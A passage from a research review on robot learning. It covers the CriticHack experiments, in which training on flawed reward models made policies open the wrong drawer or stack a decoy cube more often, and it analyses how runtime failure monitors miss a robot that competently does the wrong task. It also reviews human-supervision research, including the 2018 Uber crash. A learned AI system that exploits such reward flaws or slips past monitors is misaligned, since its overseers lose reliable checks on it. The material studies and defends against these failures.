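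Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, wanted to train their model on failed attempts as well, but it is hard to label how much progress a failed attempt makes at each moment. They therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos, which requires no such labels. Some pairs showed a success and a failure at the same task. Others matched an ordinary video with one that ran partly backwards, or a video of the instructed task with one of a different task, which the model learned to score as zero progress. The training data included over a million recordings from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people.

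Training with Robometer's scores raised the success rate of a π0 policy on a real arm from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. Training with RoboReward's scores raised it to 55%. The researchers attributed the difference to RoboReward often giving its top score when the robot had done something other than the assigned task, such as picking up the wrong object.

Reward models can be useful without being precise. In *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a model rated progress on an 11-point scale from 0 to 1, and its ratings were within 0.2 of the reference value only about half the time. Using them still improved policies on all four real-robot tasks tested. Random errors may largely cancel out over many attempts, but consistently overrating one kind of mistake will not. Luo and colleagues looked for this kind of error in Robometer.

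### The CriticHack experiments

The drawer robot in CriticHack ran a policy built for that one task. The part of the policy that training changed had about 250 million adjustable numbers. The robot was told to open the middle drawer, and the upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt counted as a success if the middle drawer ended at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counted as a wrong-object failure if the robot had pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out. The simulator measured both drawers exactly, while Robometer received only eight images from each attempt.

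Before training with rewards, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Each training run then used 5,040 new attempts. For comparison, Luo and colleagues ran the same training with the simulator's own measure of how far the middle drawer had opened.

| Reward used in training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-object failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
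| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer's published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The small rise under true completion is within the margin of error. Wrong-object failures rose in all five Robometer runs, by 9.2 to 13.5 points. Because the task, policy and training method were the same throughout, the reward must have caused the difference.

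In a related set of drawer attempts, Robometer's test for task completion was met in 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. The published recipe uses this test to decide when to stop, so it may not do better, even though it also rewards progress throughout an attempt. Someone who used the test as a runtime monitor would be more likely to get a completion signal when the robot had opened the wrong drawer than when it had succeeded.

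Luo and colleagues then ran the trained policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 trials for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% before training with rewards to 24.2% after training on Robometer and to 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures between the two trained conditions has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is well supported but its size is uncertain.

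To find out what Robometer's scores failed to capture, the researchers used it to score the same videos with other instructions. "Pick up the cup" brought all the scores close to zero, so the scores did depend on the instruction. But with "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still scored higher than those that opened the top one. The scores reflected the instruction to open a drawer, but not which drawer it specified.

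This is surprising because Robometer had learned to give no credit when a robot performed a different task from the one in the instruction. A possible explanation is that two recordings from a large collection usually differ in many ways besides the task, so Robometer could often tell them apart without using the name of the object in the instruction. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

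### Why the usual checks passed

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures, and that the robot's success rate rises during training. The first check usually uses the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

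On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer had an AUROC of 0.850, which looks good. Against wrong-object failures alone, it was 0.539, close to guessing. The overall figure hides this because only 72 of the 424 failures were wrong-object failures. In the other 352, the robot mostly made little progress, and Robometer separated these from successes with an AUROC of 0.914. The overall figure is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures:

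(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850.

A reward model can therefore score well on this check by recognising robots that achieve nothing. The mathematical results described earlier show more generally that a low average error does not guarantee a good policy after training.

The second check passed because the success rate rose. In a related study that began from a different policy, the researchers compared attempts from the same starting conditions before and after training. Of the attempts that had achieved little before training, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-object failures. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement.

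### The reweighting rule

Luo and colleagues explain these results with a known formula. Training of this kind usually raises the average score while penalising the policy for moving away from its starting behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If all attempts with the same outcome had the same score, the rule for outcomes would be

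new share = old share × exp(score/β) / total,

where the total is the sum of old share × exp(score/β) over all outcomes.

With the drawer policy's starting rates, β = 0.5 and illustrative scores close to the real averages for the two kinds of drawer opening, the calculation is as follows:

| Outcome | Old share | Score | exp(score/0.5) | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.60 | 3.32 | 0.571 | 28% |
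| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.55 | 3.00 | 0.424 | 21% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.025 | 51% |

Success has the highest score, but training makes both success and wrong-object failures more common, and the other failures less common. When training changes the robot's behavior only slightly, an outcome becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, which is about 0.32 here. Training can therefore make a mistake more common even when the reward model ranks success first.

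Stronger training, which corresponds to a smaller β, can make the robot succeed less often. If the wrong drawer scored 0.65 instead of 0.55, success would rise to about 41% with β = 0.1. With β = 0.02, it would fall to about 9%, and the robot would open the wrong drawer in nearly all the remaining attempts. Luo and colleagues observed a similar drop in a more restricted set-up, where training could only choose among 24 fixed sequences of random numbers that determined the robot's movements. In one run of 64 test attempts, successes fell from 12 to 4 while wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54.

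The rule's predictions are approximate because it can only redistribute behaviour that the starting policy already shows, whereas full training also creates new behaviour. Applied to the drawer policy's actual scores, the rule predicted increases of 9.7 points in success and 7.2 points in wrong-object failures. Over eight runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points.

### Predicting the failure before training

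An explanation fitted to one result is weak evidence, so Luo and colleagues used the rule to make predictions about a second task. A simulated arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose between the cubes mainly by position. Robometer gave higher scores when the arm took the cube in the lower position, provided that both cubes were reddish.

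The rule therefore predicted that training would make the arm stack a near-red decoy more often if the decoy was in the lower position, but not if the two cubes swapped places. It also predicted no increase in a third arrangement, which kept the target in the upper position and mixed near-red decoys with blue ones, which Robometer could recognise as wrong. All three predictions were right. Wrong-object stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the first arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. When the researchers rewarded true success instead, these stacks also disappeared in the first arrangement.

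These results also help reconcile CriticHack with the large gains Liang and colleagues reported on a real arm. Training with Robometer can correct a robot's mistake when Robometer scores the mistake low enough, as it did with the blue cube.

The same reasoning gives developers a check to run before training. They let the starting policy make some attempts, label the outcomes and score each attempt with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace, training is likely to make them more common. Luo and colleagues applied the check in nine studies, and the prediction was correct in all of them. They made seven of the predictions before training. The check took 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for a training run. On a real robot, a person would have to label the videos. In the physical drawer trials, the starting policy's wrong-object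 failures scored 0.59 on average and its successes only 0.34, so the check would have given a clear warning.

The difficult part is deciding which attempts a mistake could replace. With the drawers, opening the wrong one could replace any other outcome, so the researchers compared its score with the average for all attempts. In the stacking task, the policy was in effect choosing between the two cubes, so they compared decoy stacks with correct stacks. When the near-red decoy was in the upper position, decoy stacks scored about 0.52 and the average attempt 0.34. The comparison used for the drawers would therefore have predicted an increase that did not happen. Developers who do not know how their policy makes its choices could make the wrong prediction.

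### Repairing the reward

If the check gives a warning, training more gently only slows the problem. Luo and colleagues also tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". This made matters worse, because failures involving the wrong object then scored higher than successes.

Changing the images worked. After each simulated attempt, a program put every object that the instruction did not name back where it had started, redrew the images and gave them to Robometer to score. If the robot had wrongly opened the upper drawer, the new images showed it closed, so the robot got little credit. Nobody had to label any attempts. In simulation, training on these scores raised drawer success by 14.1 points and left wrong-object failures almost unchanged, much like training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, wrong-object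 stacks fell from 20% to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, 10.8% of trials ended in wrong-object failures, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training.

Two comparisons support the explanation. Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than 1 mm, made the drawer policy much worse. The starting policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successful attempts, so the rule left nearly every success unrewarded.

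The repair requires a simulator that can reset objects and a reliable way to work out which objects an instruction refers to. It would also hide some damage. If the robot knocked over a glass that the instruction did not mention, the new images would show the glass upright, so the reward would not discourage the robot from doing it again.

### How far the results extend

CriticHack covers two simulated tasks, and the researchers tried only one of them on a physical arm. Both tasks made the wrong object easy to choose. The upper drawer was already partly open, and half of the demonstrations used to train the stacking policy had stacked the decoy. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of the 29 settings of the restricted version, which used Robometer and an older reward model. The experiments do not show how common such increases are when developers train robots for ordinary work.

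The policies were also small and specific to one task. A large VLA might start with fewer wrong-object failures for training to amplify. But the VLAs in the imitation tests often handled the wrong object even in familiar scenes, and a reward model that rewarded this could make it more frequent. Nobody has yet published the equivalent experiment on a VLA with outcomes measured as carefully.

Luo and colleagues also knew in advance which mistake to count. In a kitchen, a robot might open the wrong cupboard, take the wrong jar or put the right jar on the wrong shelf, and a developer who labelled only the first mistake would miss the other two. The developer could find some of these mistakes before training by watching the starting policy's highest-scoring failures, but not those that first appear during training.

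## Tests of software that watches robots for failures

Developers cannot find every mistake before a robot starts work, so several research groups have built runtime monitors, whose alarms let the robot stop, back up or ask a person for help. In tests, monitors catch many drops, collisions and stalls. There is much less evidence that they catch a robot competently doing the wrong task, and most monitors measure little that would reveal such an error.

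### What monitors measure

One signal is unfamiliarity. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, take the numbers inside the policy's network just before it outputs a movement and calculate how far they are from those produced by the training data:

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

Here f is the current list of numbers, μ is the average list in training, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and which of them vary together. Suppose two numbers usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are two standard deviations above average, d² is about 4. If one is two standard deviations above average and the other is two below, d² is 80, although neither number is unusual by itself.

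FIPER, a monitor that Römer and colleagues presented in 2025, detects unfamiliar camera views with two small networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to copy its output on familiar views. The copy is usually worse on an unfamiliar view, so FIPER uses the size of the error as an alarm score.

Another signal is inconsistency between successive plans. In most of Seligmann and colleagues' tests with π0.5, the policy planned 20 movements, carried out ten and then planned again, which gave it two plans for the same ten movements. When a policy is working well, the two usually agree. VLA-FAIL measures the gap between them and divides it by the distance the new plan covers, because a given gap matters more in slow, precise work. A gap of 1 cm counts as 0.1 in a 10 cm movement and 0.5 in a 2 cm movement. Robots also change their plans during successful attempts, so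 the monitor smooths this score over time. It raises an alarm if either inconsistency or unfamiliarity is too high.

Comparing a single pair of plans can mislead if the policy could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side. The STAC method in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) therefore draws many plans at each planning step, measures how much their distribution has changed since the last step, and adds up the changes over the attempt. FIPER also draws several plans, but it measures how much they differ from one another at one moment.

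Other monitors learn to recognise failure from the policy's internal state. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network to output a score for the likelihood of failure, using recordings of successful and failed attempts. In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) criticise this method for labelling every moment of a failed attempt as a failure. A robot may pick up a carrot perfectly and only then miss the bowl. Their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, also learns only from the outcome of each attempt, but it is trained to make the highest score in a failed attempt exceed the highest score in a successful one. It is also trained to make the scores in a failed attempt higher on average after their sharpest rise than before it.

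Lack of progress is a further sign of failure. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, fit a linear probe, a weighted sum of the policy's internal numbers, to estimate what fraction of a task remains. They need only successful demonstrations, in which the fraction falls steadily from 1 to 0. If successful attempts last T seconds on average, the alarm score after t seconds is

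score = estimated fraction remaining − (1 − t/T).

Suppose T is 20 seconds. After 15 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain. If the probe's estimate is 0.6, the score is 0.35, which means the robot is well behind.

Finally, a vision-language model, a general model trained on pictures and text, can check the video for failures. Agia gave GPT-4o the video so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asked whether the robot was failing. Given only the latest image, GPT-4o classified every successful attempt at closing a box as a failure. Given the video, it misclassified 9% of successful attempts. Agia's full system, Sentinel, raises an alarm if either STAC or the vision-language model does.

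### Setting the alarm threshold

Most of these signals are numbers, so developers have to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction sets the threshold using attempts known to have succeeded. Suppose a developer records 19 successful attempts, notes the highest score in each, and sets the threshold at the highest of the 19. If the next successful attempt takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first and causing a false alarm, however crude the signal is.

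The 5% is an average over possible sets of 19 attempts, so an unlucky set can give a higher rate. Smaller sets give weaker guarantees. Agia calibrated on ten successful attempts in his test on a physical robot, and even a threshold at the highest of ten scores guarantees only that the average rate is at most about 9% (1 in 11). Seligmann and colleagues used 20 and point out that a single odd attempt can raise the threshold so far that a monitor misses most failures. In one block-stacking test, their unfamiliarity signal caught only 3% of failures.

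Conformal prediction calibrated on successes also gives no guarantee about missed failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy the false-alarm limit. Agia notes that a guarantee about detection would also require recorded failures that resemble the ones that occur later.

The false-alarm guarantee depends on new successful attempts being like the old ones. New lighting or different boxes may raise the scores of attempts that succeed. In Agia's simulated box-closing experiment, one monitor compared the policy's internal summary of the scene with those from earlier successes. With familiar boxes, it raised false alarms in 2% of successful attempts. With boxes of different sizes, the policy still succeeded in 41% of attempts, but the monitor raised a false alarm in every successful one. The false-alarm rate for a version of STAC rose only from 6% to 7%, because the policy's plans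 stayed consistent when it succeeded.

The same problem arises with new tasks. Park and colleagues calibrated their monitor on successful attempts at some tasks and used it on others. They acknowledge that this makes the guarantee only approximate, though successful attempts scored similarly on both sets of tasks. Developers thus lose the guarantee in unfamiliar conditions, where robots are most likely to fail.

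### Detection rates, false alarms and warning time

The table shows results when each signal's threshold is set to target a false alarm rate of about 5%. A false alarm is any alarm during a successful attempt. All rows except Sentinel's are for π0.5.

| Monitor | Test | Failures caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | Physical robot, 1 task | 100% | 10% |
| VLA-FAIL | Physical robot, 5 tasks | 33–89% | 0–33% |
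| FIPER (disagreement between plans only) | Same 5 tasks | 13–82% | 1–12% |
| Progress probe | Simulation, 6 tasks | 64% | 5% |
| SAFE (two versions) | Same 6 tasks | 72% and 77% | 5% |

Sentinel's figures come from only ten failed and ten successful attempts at pushing a chair, so one different outcome would change either rate by ten percentage points. Seligmann and colleagues also tested a sixth task, stacking cups, but the ranges above exclude it because their table gives identical figures for two policies.

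SAFE's developers tested it on three VLAs, in simulation and on physical robots, including on tasks it had not trained on. Park and colleagues later compared it with Hide-and-Seek by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes without a false alarm. Guessing scores 50%. On a physical arm, with tasks the monitors had not trained on, Hide-and-Seek scored 91% for moving cubes and 97% for kitchen tasks, compared with 80% and 88% for the better version of SAFE. In simulation, scores on new tasks ranged from 71% to 89% for Hide-and-Seek and from 64% to 80% for SAFE. FIPER's plan-disagreement signal scored about 60%. These results are averages over thresholds meant to give false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%, which would be high for a robot at work.

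How early an alarm comes matters as much as whether it comes. In the chair test, Sentinel's alarms came an average of 9.6 seconds after the start. Agia designed Sentinel to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, the progress probe raised its alarms 60% of the way through failed attempts on average. By the halfway point, it had caught only 19% of failures, while the faster version of SAFE had caught 37%.

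Hide-and-Seek did better on timing. For the failures it caught in simulation, its alarms came before the failure began, by an average of 2% to 8% of the attempt's length, or about one to five seconds in a one-minute task. A vision-language model, GPT-5.2, marked when each failure began, and human raters agreed with it in 91% of their judgements. A few seconds is enough for software to stop an arm, but gives a person little time to work out what is wrong.

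A monitor that does well in one test can perform poorly in another. In Agia's tests, STAC scored over 90% balanced accuracy on a simulated pushing task. In Bhardwaj and colleagues' simulation, which used a different policy, its AUROC for telling failed attempts from successful ones was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. In their tests on a physical arm, the progress probe's AUROC for separating failed moments from normal ones was 0.92 for moving an open bag of sweets and 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where spilled beans took up very little of the image.

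The length of an attempt can also distort the results. If a test ends successful attempts as soon as the task is done but lets failed ones run to the time limit, a monitor can score well by flagging long attempts. Seligmann and colleagues avoided this by running every attempt to the time limit. This matters especially for the progress probe, because its score rises with elapsed time unless the estimated fraction remaining falls.

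### When failures are rare

Suppose a robot carries out 10,000 tasks and fails at 1% of them. A monitor catches 90% of failures and raises false alarms in 5% of successes. Of the 100 failures, it catches 90 and misses ten. Of the 9,900 successes, it flags 495. Only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15%, are right. In general,

share of alarms that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the failure rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate.

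Most tests don't reveal this problem because failures are common in them. Half of the attempts in Bhardwaj and colleagues' tests failed, and at that rate 95% of the same monitor's alarms would be correct. The problem appears even when failures are only moderately rare. In one set of simulated LIBERO-Plus tasks, where π0.5 failed 12% of the time, VLA-FAIL caught 78% of failures, but only 48% of its alarms were correct.

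The false-alarm rate in the example with 10,000 tasks would have to fall to 0.9% for half of the alarms to be correct, and to 0.1% for nine in ten. By the ranking argument, guaranteeing a rate of 0.1% takes about 1,000 successful attempts for calibration, and the guarantee holds only if conditions then stay the same. Raising the threshold enough to reach that rate would also make the monitor miss more failures.

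Developers could instead require a second monitor to confirm each alarm. If it had the same error rates and erred independently, 81 correct alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so roughly three quarters would be correct. In practice, an odd-looking scene might mislead both monitors. Requiring agreement also gives up the main benefit of Sentinel and VLA-FAIL, which combine signals because each signal catches failures that the other misses.

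Whether 495 false alarms are acceptable depends on the consequences of each one. If the robot just pauses for two seconds to check its grip, a false alarm may do little harm. If every alarm goes to a person, most will waste that person's time, and they may stop checking alarms carefully.

### A robot that smoothly does the wrong task

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the yellow cube in a container, and it smoothly puts the green cube there instead. A monitor that uses only the robot's planned movements cannot distinguish this error from a correct response to "put the green cube in the container", because the movements are the same. Calibration makes the problem worse, because a threshold that flags at most 5% of correct green-cube attempts will also flag at most about 5% of attempts in which the robot moves the green cube by mistake.

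Such a monitor could still help if the policy switched between the cubes, since its plans would then conflict. But a policy that has learned to go for the green cube in this scene should plan consistently. Agia designed Sentinel to address this gap and gives the example of a policy that confidently puts an object in the wrong place. STAC alone caught 44% of simulated failures in which the plans stayed consistent.

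Checking for unfamiliarity is not much better at catching a robot that does the wrong task. The robots in the imitation tests often did so by falling back on a practised routine, so the numbers just before the movement may look quite normal. An unusual scene may trigger an alarm, but it would probably do so even if the robot were doing the right task. Seligmann and colleagues say that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that ignores its instruction.

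The progress probe has a similar weakness. It learns to estimate how much of a task remains, but a robot putting away the wrong cube may progress at the normal speed. The instruction affects the policy's internal state, so a mismatch between the instruction and the robot's actions might disturb the estimate, but the probe was not trained on any examples of this.

Monitors trained on failures, such as SAFE and Hide-and-Seek, have a better chance of detecting that a robot is going for the wrong object. *SAFE* reports that the internal state of a vision-language-action model (VLA) carries information about success and failure that is similar across tasks. If the training recordings include wrong-object attempts, a detector might learn to recognise a conflict between the instruction and the movement. Park and colleagues illustrate one failure in which the robot grasped the wrong object, but the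 robot then dropped it and stalled, and either the drop or the stall could explain a high failure score.

A more direct method would be to read the robot's target from its internal state and compare it with the instruction. Chen, Hou and colleagues found that replacing part of π0.5's internal state often sent the arm towards another object, which suggests that the state contains the target. None of the monitors described here makes this comparison.

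The published tests provide little evidence of how often monitors catch such failures. Agia trained a separate policy for each task, so the robot had no other instruction to follow by mistake. His vision-language model most easily caught failures in which the robot stalled or drifted away. Bhardwaj and colleagues do not break down the failures in their tests by type.

In one of Seligmann and colleagues' tasks, the robot was told which of two coloured cups to put into a toy mixer. VLA-FAIL caught only 33% of π0.5's failures on this task, its lowest rate, while FIPER's plan-disagreement signal caught 77%. VLA-FAIL caught 92% of a smaller policy's failures on the same task. The low figure might be due to the robot choosing the wrong cup or to trouble opening or closing the mixer, but the paper does not include separate counts for the two. Park and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to name the type of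 each failure, with "wrong-object" as one option, so these counts may exist, but they are not in the paper.

Without such counts, a good overall detection rate can hide a serious gap, as Robometer's overall AUROC did. If 17% of failures involved the wrong drawer, as in the drawer experiments, a monitor could catch only 10% of those and 95% of the rest, and still catch 81% overall. If further training made wrong-drawer failures more common, the monitor's detection rate would fall even though the monitor hadn't changed.

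### Comparing behaviour with the instruction

A monitor that receives both the video and the instruction has the information it needs to notice the wrong cube. It can judge the same movements right under one instruction and wrong under another. It also doesn't need recordings of that robot failing. In Agia's simulations, adding a vision-language model to STAC raised the detection rate for consistent failures from 44% to 93% and the false alarm rate by seven percentage points. In the chair test, the vision-language model alone caught nine of the ten failures and raised no false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues suggest adding such a model to VLA-FAIL to catch failures that VLA-FAIL misses.

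These models are slow, however. GPT-4o took an average of 14 seconds to answer in Agia's tests, and its alarms in the chair test came about three seconds later than STAC's. A smaller model that Park and colleagues ran on their own hardware took 2.3 seconds per judgement, compared with a thousandth of a second for Hide-and-Seek. A robot can put a cube in a container in 2.3 seconds. A late alarm is still useful if someone can take the cube out, but not if the robot has poured the wrong liquid. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may well be faster and more accurate.

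Park and colleagues also found that their vision-language monitor had a lower balanced accuracy than Hide-and-Seek, at 71% compared with 84%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because their rule counted an attempt as a failure if the model reported a failure at any single moment. If a model wrongly reports a failure in 1% of checks, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in 63% of successful attempts that are each checked 100 times. Requiring several reports in a row, or calibrating the number required, might have narrowed the gap.

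A monitor may receive the robot's instruction but not use all of it. Robometer receives the instruction, but its scores in the drawer experiments did not reflect which drawer the instruction named. Bhardwaj and colleagues used Robometer's progress estimate as a runtime monitor. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it caught 33% of failures, and 72% after further training on successes and failures from the same tasks. Neither figure separately measures how well it catches failures in which the robot acts on the wrong object.

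Using one model for both training and monitoring is particularly risky, because training a robot on the model's scores makes the mistakes that the model misses more common, and the model will miss them again when it monitors the robot. A monitor can also lose its independence when developers use it to choose the robot's movements. Park and colleagues had π0 propose several plans at each step and carried out the one that Hide-and-Seek scored as least likely to fail, which raised the success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%. But this selection favours plans with low failure scores, including bad plans that the monitor fails to recognise, so the absence of a warning during such an attempt is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

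Researchers could use existing methods to test monitors on wrong-task failures. For a monitor that judges video, they can pair a recording of a successful attempt with the instruction for a different task in the same scene and check whether the monitor raises an alarm. For a monitor that reads the policy's internal state, they need attempts in which the policy received one instruction and carried out another. Fang and colleagues' instructions for unpractised tasks in familiar scenes would often produce such attempts.

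## Studies of people supervising robots

Developers usually count on a person to step in when a monitor raises an alarm or misses a problem. Psychologists were studying how well people do this long before robots learned their behaviour from data. Most of their evidence comes from control rooms, aircraft and cars, so it applies to learned robots only to the extent that supervising them is similar.

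### What automation leaves for people to do

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined industrial plants that designers had automated partly because they thought human operators were unreliable. She argued that such designers still leave the operators every task the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operators have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators brought a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few adjustments, while beginners repeatedly overshot the target in both directions. An expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner, and has to take over when something has already gone wrong. They also don't know the plant's current state well. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes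 early to learn what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that much time.

According to research from 1950 that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor for problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

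Bainbridge also calls checking a computer's decisions an "impossible task" when a company has installed the computer because it decides better than people do. The operator can then judge only whether a decision seems acceptable. This applies more to a robot that plans routes for a whole warehouse than to many other robots, such as one that delivers parcels, because almost anyone who reads the label can tell whether a parcel has reached the right bench.

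Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies too. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice at work. People who correct robots during training, as in the procedure of Amin and colleagues, take over often enough to stay in practice, but people who supervise the finished product may not.

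### Vigilance and over-trust

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash, reviews later research on "automation complacency", people's failure to monitor an automated system closely enough. Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. It is weaker in simple tasks. People are also worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail, so a more reliable system can make its supervisor less attentive.

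The NTSB gives the direction of these effects but not their size, which matters when a company improves a robot. Suppose a robot makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 80 of them. An improved version makes only 20 mistakes in the same number of tasks, but the supervisor now trusts it and catches only six. The robot makes 80% fewer mistakes, but the number the supervisor misses falls by only 30%, from 20 to 14. If the supervisor paid even less attention, the reduction would be smaller. The number missed could rise only if the supervisor had been catching most of the mistakes before.

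In the labelling experiment mentioned earlier, extra effort and a favourable view of AI also made people correct fewer errors, so boredom is not the only cause of over-trust. The work of checking a computer can also outweigh the benefit of its help. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with computer assistance because the operator still made the decisions and had to check the computer as well.

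One proposed way to keep supervisors attentive is to add artificial events for them to detect. Bainbridge warns against doing this by making the computer fail more often, since operators would stop trusting it. Someone supervising a robot could instead see recorded mistakes mixed in with live video, which would test attention without making the robot less reliable.

### The Uber test-car crash of 2018

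On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
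| 5.6 | The software first detects the pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, bringing the pedestrian into an attentive driver's normal view |
| 1.2 | The software determines that a collision is imminent and holds off braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and prevent the crash. The operator had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds.

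Uber had left the operator as almost the only safeguard. Its engineers had switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. They had also designed the software not to make an emergency stop if braking could soften a crash but not prevent it. The one-second delay was meant to filter out false alarms and give the operator time to take control. Five months earlier, the company had cut the operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators but rarely reviewed the footage.

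The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight as a contributing factor. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4*, a page on a consultant's website, that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine runs of the same route. The NTSB's view that people are "very poor at this task" supports him. But the car had been driving itself for only about 19 minutes, less than the half hour in Bainbridge's account, and the video had been playing from the start. So the crash is better evidence of over-trust and lax management than of attention declining during a shift.

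The crash also involved a capability failure rather than a wrong goal. The software repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian between vehicle, bicycle and other, and never predicted her path. A single crash cannot show how often safety operators fail, but this one shows that a person in the driver's seat may not be watching. Uber later went back to two operators, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

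### How many robots one person can handle

Uber's test car had an operator to itself. A company that wants to save labour needs one person to look after many robots, and a measure called fan-out estimates how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, based it on neglect time, which is how long a person can leave a robot alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long it takes to serve the robot when it needs attention. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on controlling groups of military robots, gives the formula:

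fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time.

If a robot can work alone for 10 minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, the fan-out is (600 + 30) / 30 = 21 robots. The person helps each robot for 30 seconds in turn and gets back to the first one after 630 seconds, just as it needs help again.

People have managed fewer robots in experiments. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood had people direct simulated robots in a search task. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that the benefit of adding robots diminished at about eight. Olsen and Wood expected this limit to depend heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work that puts the limit at 8 to 12 robots. These figures may be too low for robots that work mostly alone, because answering an occasional question takes less thought than choosing goals for robots.

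Measurements in *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot-learning paper, give much higher estimates. The researchers recorded how long a robot ran during each of four tasks and how long a person spent intervening. The robot ran for 2,472 seconds with 21 seconds of intervention on the task that needed the least help, and for 1,365 seconds with 42 seconds of intervention on the task that needed the most. The formula gives fan-outs of about 118 and 33. The researchers calculated that ten such robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one person's time. They did not run ten robots together, and they note that the averages "do not bound simultaneous alerts or waiting times".

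That caveat applies to the fan-out formula in general. With 21 robots, the person in the example has no spare time, so nobody waits only if the requests come one after another at even intervals. Requests that arrive independently will sometimes bunch together. For one person serving requests from a large group of robots, a standard queueing formula puts the average wait at

interaction time × u / (1 − u),

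where u is the share of time that the person is busy. The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and that some take much longer to handle than others. With an average interaction of 30 seconds, the average wait is 30 seconds if the person is busy half the time and four and a half minutes if the person is busy 90% of the time. A company can therefore handle independent requests by leaving its staff some slack.

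Slack helps much less when a shared cause makes all the robots need help at once. If all 21 robots stop together, the last one waits ten minutes and the average wait is five. Robots that run the same policy are prone to this, because a situation that one can't handle is likely to stop the others too.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

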